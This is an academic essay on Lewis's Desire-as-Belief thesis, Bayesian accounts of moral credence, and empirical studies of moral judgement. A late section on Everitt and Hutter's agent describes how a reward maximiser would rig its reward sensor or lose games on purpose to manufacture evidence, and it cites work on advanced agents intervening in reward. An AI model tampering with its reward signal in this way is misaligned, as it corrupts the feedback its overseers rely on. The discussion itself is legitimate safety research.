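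But we could also measure what Nora wants by giving the worlds in which she gets the job a value of 20 and the others 0, and keeping those values fixed whatever she learns. The job then has desirability 20 before and after she hears that it is hers, so Invariance holds. The desirability of the tautology instead rises from 10 to 20, because she now expects a better world than before. On both scales, having the job is 20 better than not having it, and only the position of zero differs. Schwarz warns against drawing substantive conclusions from the choice of a scale, and says that Jeffrey made much the same point in 1977. Stefánsson's *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014) mentions that both Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce accepted a thesis that implies Invariance, although it argues that they shouldn't have.

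The example of the minister used the fixed scale, and on that scale Lewis's argument works. Jeffrey's scale blocks the argument but creates another difficulty for Desire-as-Belief. On a scale where tautologies always have the same desirability, say *k*, anything a person has become certain of also has desirability *k*. According to the thesis, her credence that it is good must then be *k* too. So if Nora learns that an earthquake has destroyed a city and that a new vaccine works, she must be exactly as confident that the earthquake is good as that the vaccine is good.

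Bradley and Stefánsson answer a similar worry by saying that only the numbers change, while the ranking of worlds from better to worse stays the same. This is a fair answer for desirability, because people can choose its zero point, as they can with temperature. It doesn't help with credences in a fixed claim, where 0 means certainty that the claim is false and 1 means certainty that it is true. For the equation to be believable on Jeffrey's scale, "good" would have to mean something like "better than I now expect".

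Lewis thought his opponents had to accept Invariance anyway, because a possible world specifies everything relevant, including what would be good. Anyone assigning a value to a world can therefore follow what it specifies and ignore her own opinions. His example was a world in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. Lewis didn't believe pain was good, but he said he would give that world a high value because pain is good there.

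Bradley and Stefánsson answer that his reasoning needs worlds that specify how good it would be for those same worlds to be actual. Someone can accept the claim "it would be good if it rained tomorrow" without accepting "it would be good if it were good that it rained tomorrow", let alone an endless series of such claims. Nissan-Rozen's *Is Value Under Hypothesis Value?* (2018) disputes a related principle, that on the hypothesis that a thing has value *x*, a rational person should value it at *x*. Nissan-Rozen accepts that this principle holds trivially in some contexts, but not when people choose under moral uncertainty.

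Bradley and List give an example in which the value of a world does depend on a person's beliefs. An athlete who is slow over 100 metres but good at the high jump may prefer worlds in which the high jump counts for more in judging athletes. If he learned that he was going to run well, he might prefer the opposite. This seems right about what he wants, which is a standard that favours him, but the example doesn't show that a person's view of what is *good* should change when she learns what has happened.

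### Letting "good" mean different things in different states of mind

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proofs but change the thesis he refuted. In Lewis's version, there is a single claim, "A is good", for each proposition A, and everyone's desire for A must match their credence in that claim. Hájek and Pettit require only that, for each person in each state of mind, there is some claim in which her credence matches her desire for A. After the friend's remark, "his resignation would be good" can therefore express a different claim that now has credence 1/2, rather than the one whose credence rose to 2/3.

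Lewis had foreseen this and called it too easy. If nothing else restricts the choice, any claim with the right credence could count as the belief that matches a desire. Nora desires the minister's resignation with strength 1/2, and she has credence 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads, but nobody would say that her belief about the coin is a belief about the minister. Hájek and Pettit reply that an easy solution is still a solution. They add that some well-known ethical theories independently imply that the content of "good" or "right" varies with the speaker's state of mind.

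One such theory is the subjectivist view that "A is good" means "I approve of A". The usual complaint is that it makes disagreement impossible, because Nora's report that she approves and her brother's report that he disapproves can both be true. Lewis made a similar complaint about a theory of "if" sentences, asking how people could disagree or change their minds if it were true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people can still argue usefully if they all assume that their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude is then a sign that one of them has made a mistake.

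On another theory, an act is right if it has the best expected results *by the agent's own credences*. A doctor who prescribes the drug that her evidence favours does the right thing in this sense, even if the patient turns out to be allergic to it. If her credences change, the conditions an act must meet to be right for her change too. Hájek and Pettit point out that "rational" already works this way in decision theory, so a claim of this kind isn't mysterious. They don't endorse either theory.

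Both theories have trouble supplying the degrees of belief that the thesis needs. If the doctor knows her own credences and can do the calculation, her credence that one drug is right in this sense is 1 and her credence that the other is right is 0, however close the two drugs are. Someone who knows what she approves of is in the same position. Under the thesis, all their desires would then have strength 0 or 1, unless they were unsure of their own minds.

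### A hidden "if"

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, grants Invariance and objects to the way Lewis divided up the possibilities. Let H be the claim that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good if a good state of affairs obtained, so by Desire-as-Belief H has desirability 1 and its negation 0. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of a tautology is then Cr(H). After someone learns A, A is as desirable as a tautology, so its desirability is Cr(H given A). By Invariance, it was already that desirable before she learned it. Putting this together with the thesis gives

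Cr(A is good) = Cr(H given A)

Campbell concludes that a credence in "A is good" is a conditional credence in a good outcome, given that A is true. Lewis treats "A is good" as a separate claim with its own share of credence, which Campbell thinks begs the question. Because the conditional credence already assumes A, learning A can't change it. This guarantees that the credence in "A is good" is independent of A, which Lewis thought impossible.

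It is hard to say what someone believes when she believes that A is good. Suppose her credence in some ordinary claim X matches Cr(H given A), and both are 1/2. If she learns "A or X", she rules out only cases in which A is false, so Cr(H given A) stays at 1/2, but her credence in X rises unless she was already certain of "A or X". So no ordinary claim can keep matching the conditional credence as she learns. Lewis had proved results of this kind about "if" sentences in 1976, and Campbell expects Lewis to appeal to them.

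Campbell answers that this would be a new argument against the thesis, and that the earlier results are controversial. Yet the evidence that causes the trouble has the same form as the evidence in Nora's case. His defence succeeds only if "A is good" isn't simply true or false at each possible world. The thesis would then link desire to a relation between two claims, H and A, so there would be no single belief for a desire to equal.

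### Desire as a guide to action

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest that Lewis chose the wrong measure of desire. He used Jeffrey's, which measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and this can differ from how much good an act would do. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he is ill. If he heard that he was going to see a doctor tomorrow, he would raise it to 50%, because he would assume that he was going to develop symptoms. Let illness be worth −10 and the doctor's help +1, whether or not he is ill. As news, the visit is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 1 = −4. But going to the doctor doesn't make anyone ill, so causal decision theory keeps the chance of illness at 10% and values the visit at 0.1 × (−10) + 1 = 0. By the same calculation, staying at home is worth −1, so he should go.

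When he learns that he will go, he raises his credence that he is ill to 50%, and the causal value of the visit falls from 0 to −4. Invariance is therefore false for causal value, so Lewis's argument lacks a premise it needs.

Williams replies that the escape doesn't work for people who are already certain how every outcome depends on what they do. For them, causal value and news value are the same, so Lewis's argument still applies on a common formulation of causal decision theory. Williams finds that a formulation favoured by Joyce does block the argument, but he thinks there are independent reasons to reject that formulation.

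Byrne and Hájek offer two other replies to the proof. It may refute the thesis only for hyper-idealised agents, or decision theory may be too limited to express what Lewis's opponents believe. The first reply is awkward because the thesis is about what perfect rationality requires, though it would allow ordinary people's desires to match their beliefs most of the time.

### Two friends in the water

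Bradley and Stefánsson also give a counterexample that doesn't depend on Invariance or on how people learn. You are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and almost certain that saving Bob would be. You care about them equally, and think saving both is about twice as desirable as saving only one.

If your credence that saving your drowning friend Ann would be good is 0.95, then by Desire-as-Belief saving her has desirability 0.95. If saving a second friend is equally desirable and the values add, saving both has desirability 1.9, but your credence that saving both would be good cannot exceed 1. To keep the total within that limit, your credence that saving Ann would be good could be at most 0.5, or 1/6 if six friends were drowning. It is implausible that rationality requires you to be so unsure that saving a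 drowning friend would be good.

A defender could deny that saving both is twice as desirable. Suppose your credences are 0.9 that it would be good to save Ann and 0.95 that it would be good to save both, and that losing both has desirability 0. You can either rescue Ann for certain or try a manoeuvre that saves both friends if it works and neither if it fails. According to the thesis, you should try the manoeuvre only if its chance of success is above 0.9/0.95, or about 95%. Someone who thinks saving both is twice as desirable would try it at any chance above 50%. It may be reasonable to be more cautious than that, but it is hard to see why reason should *require* someone to think the second friend's life adds so little.

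The simple thesis uses one number for both certitude and importance. You are about equally sure that saving one friend would be good and that saving two would be good, but you don't think they are equally good. Using causal value doesn't solve this problem, since saving two people has about twice the effect of saving one. Letting "good" vary with the speaker doesn't solve it either, as long as a thing can only be good or not good.

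### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis that keeps these apart. He held that a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness. Sort the possible worlds by how good they are, and let G*i* be the claim that the world is good to degree *i*. Then

V(A) = the sum, over all degrees *i*, of *i* × Cr(G*i* given A)

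Suppose you are certain that the world is good to degree 10 if one friend survives, 20 if both do and 0 if neither does. Then saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann alone. The formula also covers uncertainty about values. Suppose Alice has credence 0.7 that the world would be good to degree 10 if she gave her £20 away, and credence 0.3 that it would be good only to degree 2. The desirability of giving is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If a good argument raises her first credence to 0.8, the desirability rises to 8.4.

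Broome's formula is nearly the same as Jeffrey's. Jeffrey averages desirability over the worlds in which A is true. If worlds that are good to degree *i* also have desirability *i*, grouping them by degree before averaging gives Broome's formula. Anyone who accepts Jeffrey's theory and can sort worlds in this way must therefore also accept Broome's thesis.

Broome's account is weaker than what Lewis's opponents wanted, though. It connects desire to credences about how good the *whole world* would be if a proposition A were true, and these needn't amount to a credence in the single claim that A is good. Williams thinks it natural to want more, because people seem to be moved by beliefs such as "giving this money to charity is good".

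Lewis did not try to refute the simplest form of this idea, which he called Desire by Necessity. In this form, there is one claim G, that something objectively good happens, and V(A) = Cr(G given A). According to Campbell, Lewis thought it comparatively unproblematic but the wrong kind of anti-Humeanism, because it implies that any two rational people with the same credences must want the same things. Campbell thinks the view can avoid this implication if G may differ from person to person. More recently, Nissan-Rozen proved in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* that Broome's thesis and three other conditions, all of which he considers reasonable, can hold together only in trivial cases.

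### The 2016 repair

Broome's formula conflicts with Jeffrey's scale. When Nora learns A, that she has the job, the desirability of A on that scale falls from 10 to 0. But conditionalizing on A never changes a credence that is already conditional on A, so the right side of Broome's formula stays the same. The two sides were equal before she learned A, so they can't still be equal.

In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (*Mind*, 2016), Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by letting the content of claims about goodness change. On their account, "the world is good to degree 10" picks out whichever worlds have desirability 10 for the person at the time. When she thought she had an even chance of the job, the worlds in which she got it were at degree 10. Once she knows she has it, those worlds are at degree 0. So her credences, her desirabilities, and the content of each claim about degrees of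 goodness all change. Similarly, "it is two degrees warmer than forecast" can become false when the forecast changes and the temperature doesn't.

They use the same idea to rescue a version of Desire-as-Belief with many degrees of goodness. In this version, the desirability of A is the average of the degrees to which A might be good, each weighted by the credence that A is good to that degree. This agrees with Broome's formula if Nora's credence that the job is good to degree 10 equals her credence that the world is good to degree 10 given that she gets it. Lewis's results about "if" sentences show that no claim with a fixed content can always match a conditional credence, but they don't apply if the content may change as she learns.

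### Whether the question stays the same

The shift is harmless for Nora's job because having the job stays 20 better than not having it, and anyone who knows how far the zero has moved can translate the old numbers into the new ones. Bradley and Stefánsson are right that an objectivist could accept this, because the ranking of worlds can stay fixed while their numbers change.

Their other example is less convincing. Someone thinks it would be very bad if the Liberal Democrats won the next British election. She then hears the party's leader set out its policies and decides that it wouldn't be as bad as she thought. Bradley and Stefánsson say that a Liberal Democrat victory now has a higher degree of goodness, so the content of the claims about those degrees has changed. But she might have learned only that, if the party wins, one of the better kinds of victory is more likely than she thought,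 which would be an ordinary change of credence about the same question.

The minister example shows what goes wrong when the content of a value claim does change. On Monday, Nora had credence 1/2 that his resignation would be good. On Tuesday, her friend's remark raised her credence in that same claim to 2/3. If her desire is still 1/2, it can equal her credence only if the words "his resignation would be good" express a different claim on Tuesday, one in which she has credence 1/2. Conditionalization determined her new credence in Monday's claim, but her credence in Tuesday's claim now has to match her desire. If she says on Tuesday "I was too doubtful yesterday", she is comparing credences in two different claims, and a friend who still means what she meant on Monday isn't disagreeing with her.

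The repaired version of Broome's formula also risks circularity, because it defines the degrees of goodness by V, which already represents how much the person desires each world. The formula then means that her desire for A is the average of her desires for the worlds in which A is true. That is correct, and no Bayesian could violate it, but it gives her no reason to want one thing rather than another. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that an anti-Humean can say that changes in the person's normative beliefs cause these desires to change. The formula is compatible with that explanation but doesn't support it over the reverse, that her desires come first.

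A defender of revisable values can more simply measure goodness on a fixed scale, let the desirability of tautologies vary, and use Broome's formula unchanged. The claims about how good the world is then keep their content, Alice can conditionalize on evidence about them, and her desires change to match. The defender has to give up the idea that for every A there is a claim "A is good" whose credence always equals the desire for A, and may also have to give up one of the conditions in Nissan-Rozen's proof.

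### What the result means for metaethics

Graham Oddie wrote in 1994 that if Lewis's argument is sound, it comes as close as any argument could to reducing realism about value to absurdity. Campbell quotes Ruth Weintraub's claim that the argument entails subjectivism about ethics, and lists her and Steven Daskal among the critics who think more plausible versions of anti-Humeanism escape it. Lewis thought that if desire did equal belief in goodness, there would be objective truths about ethics.

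The thesis is a poor test of these views, because people on both sides can accept or reject it. It is a claim about how a *rational* person's desires are related to her beliefs, not a claim that beliefs and desires are the same state or that ordinary people always want what they think is good. Michael Smith, who defended Hume's theory of motivation, allowed that reason might require anyone with certain beliefs to have certain desires, so a Humean can accept Desire-as-Belief. A cognitivist can reject it if she thinks that moral beliefs needn't motivate anyone.

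Subjectivists have as much to lose from Lewis's argument as objectivists do. Many subjectivists would like to say that a fully rational person wants things just as much as she expects them to satisfy her considered desires. If she can be uncertain about what will satisfy her, Lewis's argument applies to this version too. As for objective truths, the thesis needs only claims about goodness to which people can give credences, and all of those claims might be false. (In that case, as Bradley and Stefánsson remark, a rational person who knew the truth about value would desire nothing.)

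Oddie worried about an ideal person, who would have true beliefs about what is good and desires in harmony with them. If Lewis is right and harmony means Desire-as-Belief, no such person could also learn as a Bayesian does. But the example of the drowning friends gives everyone, including people who believe in objective goodness, a reason to reject that standard of harmony. Someone can want to save two friends twice as much as one, and be equally sure that each rescue would be good, without any fault in her beliefs or desires. Moral Bayesianism doesn't need the standard either, since Alice can revise her credence that she must give no matter how much she wants to give.

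## Whether people's moral judgements behave like probabilities

Alice can't revise her credence that she must give unless she has one. Makins doubts that many people outside moral philosophy have such credences. The betting and accuracy arguments can't settle this, because they are about how confident people *ought* to be. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues published three studies of whether people's confidence in moral claims has the structure of probability. Psychologists had long asked people to accept or reject such claims, but Cohen and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to test this.

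### Adding up two answers

A guest knows that his host will serve either coffee or tea, but not both. If his credence in tea is 0.7, his credence in coffee should be 0.3. But he may want each drink very much, and he can want tea more without having to want coffee less.

The difference comes from *finite additivity*, the rule that the credence that one of two rival possibilities is true should equal the sum of the credences in each. On a scale from 0 to 100, credences in two options should sum to 100 if exactly one of them must happen. The other basic rules of probability (no negative numbers, and 100 for certainty) mainly set the scale, so additivity is the natural rule to test.

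For their first study, Cohen and colleagues recruited 389 people through an Israeli survey website and gave them a selection from 76 dilemmas, such as whether to take a big trip to India or to South America. For some dilemmas, participants rated how strongly they believed they would choose an option, and for others how much they wanted to. They answered with a slider from "not at all" to "very much", and the researchers converted each answer to a number from 0 to 100.

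Each participant rated only one option in a dilemma. Some rated India and others rated South America, and the researchers added the two averages. Averages of 65 and 42, for example, would sum to 107, which is 7 away from 100. These distances were significantly smaller for beliefs than for desires, and the importance of the dilemma made no detectable difference. Cohen and colleagues could therefore use beliefs and desires as benchmarks for moral judgement.

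In the second study, 355 people answered questions about beliefs, desires or moral judgements, with about 20 dilemmas for each attitude. One moral dilemma was whether the participant's country should let in refugees from Africa or send them back. Participants in the moral group said to what extent they considered one of these options appropriate.

| Attitude | Average distance from 100 | Standard deviation |
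|---|---|---|
| Belief | 7.04 | 6.14 |
| Moral judgement | 10.75 | 7.36 |
| Desire | 16.62 | 10.88 |

Moral judgements were significantly closer to 100 than desires were, and they didn't differ significantly from beliefs. But a study this small can easily miss a real difference, so Cohen and colleagues also tested whether moral judgements and beliefs were practically equal. Their test required 95% of the plausible values for the difference to lie within 0.1 of zero on a standardised scale. Only 27.7% did, so the result was inconclusive. The difference between moral judgements and desires was clearer, but its plausible values ran from 0.04 to 1.34, which only just excludes zero.

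They then found that the hypothesis that moral judgements resemble beliefs predicted the data about 9.58 times better than the hypothesis that they resemble desires. This ratio doesn't rule out that moral judgements lie in between. In the fitted model, moral judgements were much further from desires (effect size 1.08) than from beliefs (0.26). Calculating the effect sizes from the averages and standard deviations in the table instead gives about 0.63 and 0.55, which would put moral judgements nearly midway. The fitted model gives less weight to unusual dilemmas, which may explain some of the difference.

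### What a sum near 100 shows

The sums describe groups, and a group can look coherent even if none of its members are. Suppose half the participants would rate every option 80 and the other half 20. Each person's two ratings would add up to 160 or 40, but the average rating for each option would be 50, so the group's sum would be 100. To test whether individuals are coherent, researchers would have to ask each person about both options, perhaps weeks apart so that people didn't adjust the second answer to match the first.

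Cohen and colleagues ruled out the explanation that people left the slider near the middle, where it started. Only about 5% of the answers in each group were near the middle, and the pattern did not change when they excluded these answers and those of 0 and 100.

A coherent person's moral ratings also may not need to add up to 100. A country can't both admit a group of refugees and send them back, so beliefs about which will happen should add up to 100. But both policies might be appropriate, or neither. Someone who is certain that both are appropriate should move the slider to "very much" for each, for a total of 200. Moral Bayesianism predicts a sum of 100 only if participants take "appropriate" to mean something like "the right one of the two". If some didn't, the average distance of 10.75 partly measures how they understood the question.

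Another problem is that "to what extent do you deem it appropriate" may measure importance instead of certitude. One participant might put the slider just past the middle because he is certain that admitting the refugees is slightly better than turning them away. Another might put it there because she can't decide whether admitting them is a solemn duty or a serious mistake. Cohen and colleagues explain that the original Hebrew word, *ra'uy*, has a moral connotation that "appropriate" lacks, and that people in a pilot study classified the dilemmas as moral. This is good evidence that participants were making moral judgements, but it doesn't show that they were reporting how sure they were.

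### Desires about moral questions

The third study tested whether people's desires also become roughly additive when the subject is moral, as they should if people's moral judgements are roughly additive and people want things about as much as they judge them right. The prediction treats Desire-as-Belief as a description of ordinary people, so Lewis's proof that ideally rational people can't always satisfy it is no objection.

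Cohen and colleagues gave 21 moral dilemmas to 717 people. Of these, 229 said what they believed would happen, 243 said what they wanted to happen and 245 said what was appropriate. The more appropriate one group judged an option, the more another group tended to want it, whereas beliefs about what would happen correlated with neither. The sums for desires were significantly closer to 100 than for the non-moral dilemmas in the first two studies.

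Both results fit the prediction, but the second weakens the case from the previous study. In that study, participants gave moral judgements about moral dilemmas and desires about non-moral ones. If desires about moral dilemmas also sum to nearly 100, the subject matter may explain some of the difference that Cohen and colleagues attributed to the kind of attitude. A noncognitivist who thinks that moral judgements *are* a special sort of desire would expect the two to correlate and to have similar sums. The third study collected all three attitudes on the same dilemmas, as a fair comparison requires, but the additivity test that Cohen and colleagues report from it compares moral desires only with non-moral ones.

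Cohen and colleagues think that cognitivists should expect both results and that noncognitivists will find them harder to explain. They are still surprised by the support for Desire-as-Belief, because they think it plausible that desires follow expected moral value, much as Broome proposed. Such desires depend on importance as well as certitude. They would match certitude alone only if every act were either permissible or impermissible, with no degrees in between, and participants probably didn't see the dilemmas that way.

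### Learning that other people disagree

None of these participants received new evidence, so the studies can't show whether people conditionalize. Someone's credences could add up correctly on both Monday and Tuesday even if she had changed them overnight for no reason.

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured changes in people's moral judgements and confidence. They took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and said how confident they were. Some then saw what proportion of Reddit users agreed with them, but not the users' reasons, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then gave their verdict and rated their confidence again.

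In the control group, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning that the participant switched verdict or became less confident. Among participants who saw how opinion was divided, 15.9% of judgements weakened, with 27.3% for those who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Many people also became more confident, especially when they found most users agreed with them.

A Bayesian should move in this direction if she thinks other people's verdicts are more likely to be right than wrong. The shift also shows that people do respond to bare moral testimony, whether or not Hills is right that they shouldn't. But nearly three-quarters of the minority judgements didn't weaken, and this isn't necessarily irrational. One participant wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." If she thinks Reddit users would be equally likely to condemn someone whether or not he had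 done wrong, their verdicts are no evidence and she should ignore them. Chen and colleagues didn't ask participants how reliable they thought the users were, so nobody can calculate how far the participants should have moved. The study also measured confidence on only four levels, so it would have missed small changes.

### Learning from punishment

A Bayesian prediction needs a prior and likelihoods. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) controlled these by inventing societies that participants had no opinions about. In one story, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of his "jats". Participants rated how wrong daxing was before and after they learned what Paji did.

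If Paji cares about justice, he is more likely to punish daxing if it is wrong, so his punishment is evidence that it is. If he doesn't care about justice, he might punish it even if it isn't wrong, so his punishment is weaker evidence. The 358 participants in the first study followed this pattern. When the authority was just and they had no information about the act, they rated the act 1.28 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if he punished it than if he didn't. The gap fell to about 0.7 when the authority didn't particularly care about justice, and to about 0.3 when the story had described the act as not wrong.

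Radkani and colleagues built a Bayesian model in which an observer revises beliefs about the act and the authority's motives together. For stories not used to fit the model, its predicted changes in wrongness ratings correlated with the actual changes at 0.93. In two further studies, with 896 people, the correlation was 0.87, compared with about 0.70 for simpler models that linked harsher punishment directly to greater wrongness.

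The model also predicted a lasting disagreement. Radkani and colleagues told one group that daxing was harmful and another that it was harmless, then had both read about four harsh punishments. Afterwards, the groups were still about 2 points apart on how wrong daxing was. They had also moved about 1.7 points apart on whether the authority cared about justice, though both had started out unsure. Like Martin and Edmund, who held opposite views of moral reflection, the groups drew different conclusions from the same evidence because they began with different assumptions.

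This is the best evidence so far that Bayesian models can describe how people revise beliefs about wrongness, but it has some of the same limits as the additivity studies. The correlations compare group averages, and the ratings measure how wrong someone thinks an act is, not how sure they are that it is wrong. The model does represent uncertainty, but Radkani and colleagues estimated its size partly by fitting the model to the data. A high correlation also doesn't show that people revise their beliefs by the right amount, because the correlation would be perfect even if everyone moved exactly half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

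### How far people move

Dickinson and Villeval (2025), in *Belief Updating About Moral Norms*, measured how much people revise such beliefs in response to evidence. Their 450 American participants first tossed a coin ten times in private and earned money for each head they reported, so they could profit by lying. They then estimated the probability that certain statements were true, such as that most people in an earlier survey thought it unacceptable to report extra heads. After each estimate, they received a signal that the statement was true or false, knowing that such signals were right 75% of the time. They saw four signals for each statement and could earn a bonus for accurate estimates.

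By Bayes' rule, a "true" signal should multiply the odds by 3, because it is three times as likely if the statement is true. Equivalently, it should add ln 3 to the logarithm of the odds. Dickinson and Villeval found that people gave too little weight both to the signal and to what they had believed before. After a "true" signal, their estimates on average followed

new log-odds = 0.773 × old log-odds + 0.613 × ln 3

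Bayes' rule would replace both decimals with 1. The weight for a "false" signal was 0.621. Someone who starts at 50% and sees four "true" signals should reach about 99%, but by this formula she reaches only about 87%.

The formula also makes the order of the evidence matter. A "true" signal and a "false" one should cancel out and leave her at 50%, but she ends at about 46% if "true" comes first and about 54% if it comes second, because she has already begun to discount the earlier signal. Nissan-Rozen thought it clear that the order of moral arguments shouldn't matter. In an exploratory analysis, Dickinson and Villeval also found that people gave less weight to signals that conflicted with the norm they had expected, although all the signals were equally reliable.

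These participants were estimating what other people consider acceptable, which is a fact about a survey, so Dickinson and Villeval could say how reliable each signal was and calculate the correct answer. No experimenter could truthfully promise a signal that is right 75% of the time about whether lying for money *is* wrong. A comparable test of moral credences would have to ask participants for their own likelihoods, then check whether they revised their judgements accordingly.

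## Whether any version is a precise formal proposal

People who propose that values are beliefs about what is good have rarely specified their hypotheses and evidence as fully as Dickinson and Villeval did. A critic can fairly call the proposal a slogan until someone supplies six things:

- *A space of value hypotheses:* the rival claims among which a person divides her credence.
- *A prior:* her starting credence in each claim.
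- *A likelihood:* what each claim implies about the evidence.
- *A common scale:* a way to compare how much is at stake under different hypotheses.
- *A rule separating learning from change:* a way to tell whether someone has found out something about her values or has acquired new ones.
- *A link to choice:* a way to get from her credences to a decision.

The doctor who read the cancer test needed only two hypotheses, a prior and two likelihoods to find her new credence. A Bayesian treatment of values needs more because, unlike a tumour, a value might change when someone thinks about it. Katherine, for example, might start to want a second child by wondering whether she does.

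A proposal should at least state what kind of thing the hypotheses are and how an observation could favour one over another. Demanding every detail would be unreasonable, since subjective Bayesians let each person choose her own prior, and nobody has listed all the theories that physicists might one day consider. A commenter on *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* doubted that anyone can yet meet this standard in general. He compared expected utility theory to the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not", which mathematicians need but which is too weak to express arithmetic. He thought the richer theory needed for value doesn't exist yet.

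In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo calls his own version "a fairly inchoate idea" because, he says, he doesn't know what a world-model is. He compares the usual definition, whatever generates predictions of observations, to defining a parliament as whatever generates laws, which is true but leaves out how the members argue and compromise. He considers a kind of network whose parts can contradict one another, and which produces a single prediction by finding the probabilities that contradict the parts least. But he is suspicious of using one overall measure of contradiction, and would prefer the network to resolve most contradictions locally.

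Ngo also remarked in 2025 that values lack a ground-truth signal, which leaves it unclear what a likelihood for a goal-model would be. Some researchers have tried to use reward or behaviour as that signal.

### Reward as an exact report of utility

Wentworth and Lorell credit an idealised version of their theory to Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In the paper's running example, a judge gives a chess program a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 otherwise. A clever enough program that only maximises the reward it observes would do best by rigging its sensor to always read 1. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead treats the reward as evidence about the judge's utility function, and tries to maximise that function.

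The agent starts with a prior C(*u*) over a set of utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every state of the world. Its likelihood for a reward *r* in a state *s* is

C(r given s, u) = 1 if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

Bayes' rule then gives

C(u given s, r) = C(u) × C(r given s, u) / C(r given s)

A single reward therefore eliminates every utility function that assigns a different number to that state. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has credence 2/3 in a utility function that assigns −1 to losing and credence 1/3 in another that assigns 1. If it loses and the judge sends −1, its credence in the correct function rises to 1.

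To choose an action *a*, the agent also needs predictions, which Everitt and Hutter write as B. It calculates

V(a) = the sum, over all s, r and u, of B(s given a) × B(r given s) × C(u given s, r) × u(s)

In words, the agent considers each state and reward that might follow, works out what it would then believe about the judge's utility function, and uses those beliefs to evaluate the state.

An agent that follows this formula without restriction still cheats by losing on purpose and rigging its sensor to read 1. Its own likelihoods imply that if a lost game gives a reward of 1, losing must be worth 1, so the plan has value 1. Avoiding a loss leads to a neutral position worth 0 on both utility functions, so the agent prefers to manufacture evidence for the utility function that is easier to satisfy.

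Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may take. For every state that an action might lead to, the agent's prediction of the reward must match what its uncertainty about the utility function implies:

B(r given s) = C(r given s)

In a lost game, the agent's credences imply a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. If it had rigged the sensor, it would be certain of a reward of 1, so the rule forbids rigging. They compare this to checking the fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to open the fridge should not.

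They prove that for permitted actions the formula reduces to

V(a) = the sum, over all s and u, of B(s given a) × C(u) × u(s)

The reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. Losing honestly is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position, so the agent tries not to lose. In a small simulation with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with a rigged sensor. The restricted agent chose only among permitted states, and under most settings none of these had a rigged sensor.

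This is a formal proposal, with hypotheses, a likelihood, and a rule for choice. It also has a common scale, because every utility function is written in units of reward. But its exactness comes from assuming that, unless the agent tampers, the reward *equals* the true utility of the state. People don't satisfy this assumption. If it held for the woman who ate ant larvae, her disgust would exactly match how bad they were by her values, and she could never dismiss it as a hard-wired aversion to insects.

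The utility function also never changes. Suppose a judge rewarded a position with 1 on Monday, then changed her mind and rewarded it with −1 on Tuesday. No function assigns both numbers to the same position, so the agent would have eliminated every hypothesis and could not update. The theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend it to a sequence of actions, which utility functions to include, and how to find a prior that fits the agent's predictions.

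The choice of hypotheses can determine whether evidence helps an agent choose between them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, point out that an agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this. For example, a chess program might consider the hypotheses "winning is good" and "a sensor reading of 1 is good". Under both, it expects a reading of 1 when it wins and also when it rigs the sensor. The likelihoods are equal whatever happens, so the hypotheses' relative probability stays the same as in the prior. Everitt and Hutter's example avoids this problem because both of its utility functions depend only on the game.

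People face the same ambiguity about themselves. The commenter who discussed the singer's illness also mentioned the experience machine, an imaginary device that creates a perfect illusion of a wonderful life. Some people are horrified by the idea because they care about the world, not just their impressions of it. Others would happily go in if they could forget having done so. Someone's past rewards might fit "I value having friends" and "I value the experience of having friends" equally well, since she has always had the two together.

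### What behaviour leaves open

Other researchers try to infer what a person wants from what she does, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat it as a problem with two unknowns. One is the person's reward function R, which represents what she wants. The other is her *planner* p, which represents how she turns what she wants into behaviour, including her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, which is what she does in each situation.

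Suppose Ruth orders steak whenever it is on the menu. She may want steak and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to avoid steak but be so perverse that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing in particular and order by habit. All three descriptions fit every order she has placed or ever will place. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour.

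Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what Ruth wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Adding a minus sign to the correct reward function and another inside the correct planner gives a pair that leads to exactly the same behaviour, so "Ruth wants these things" and "Ruth wants the opposite of these things" take programs of nearly the same length. A few extra lines are also enough to turn the correct pair into a planner that ignores reward, or into a planner that perfectly pursues a reward for doing whatever Ruth does. These incorrect pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit her behaviour.

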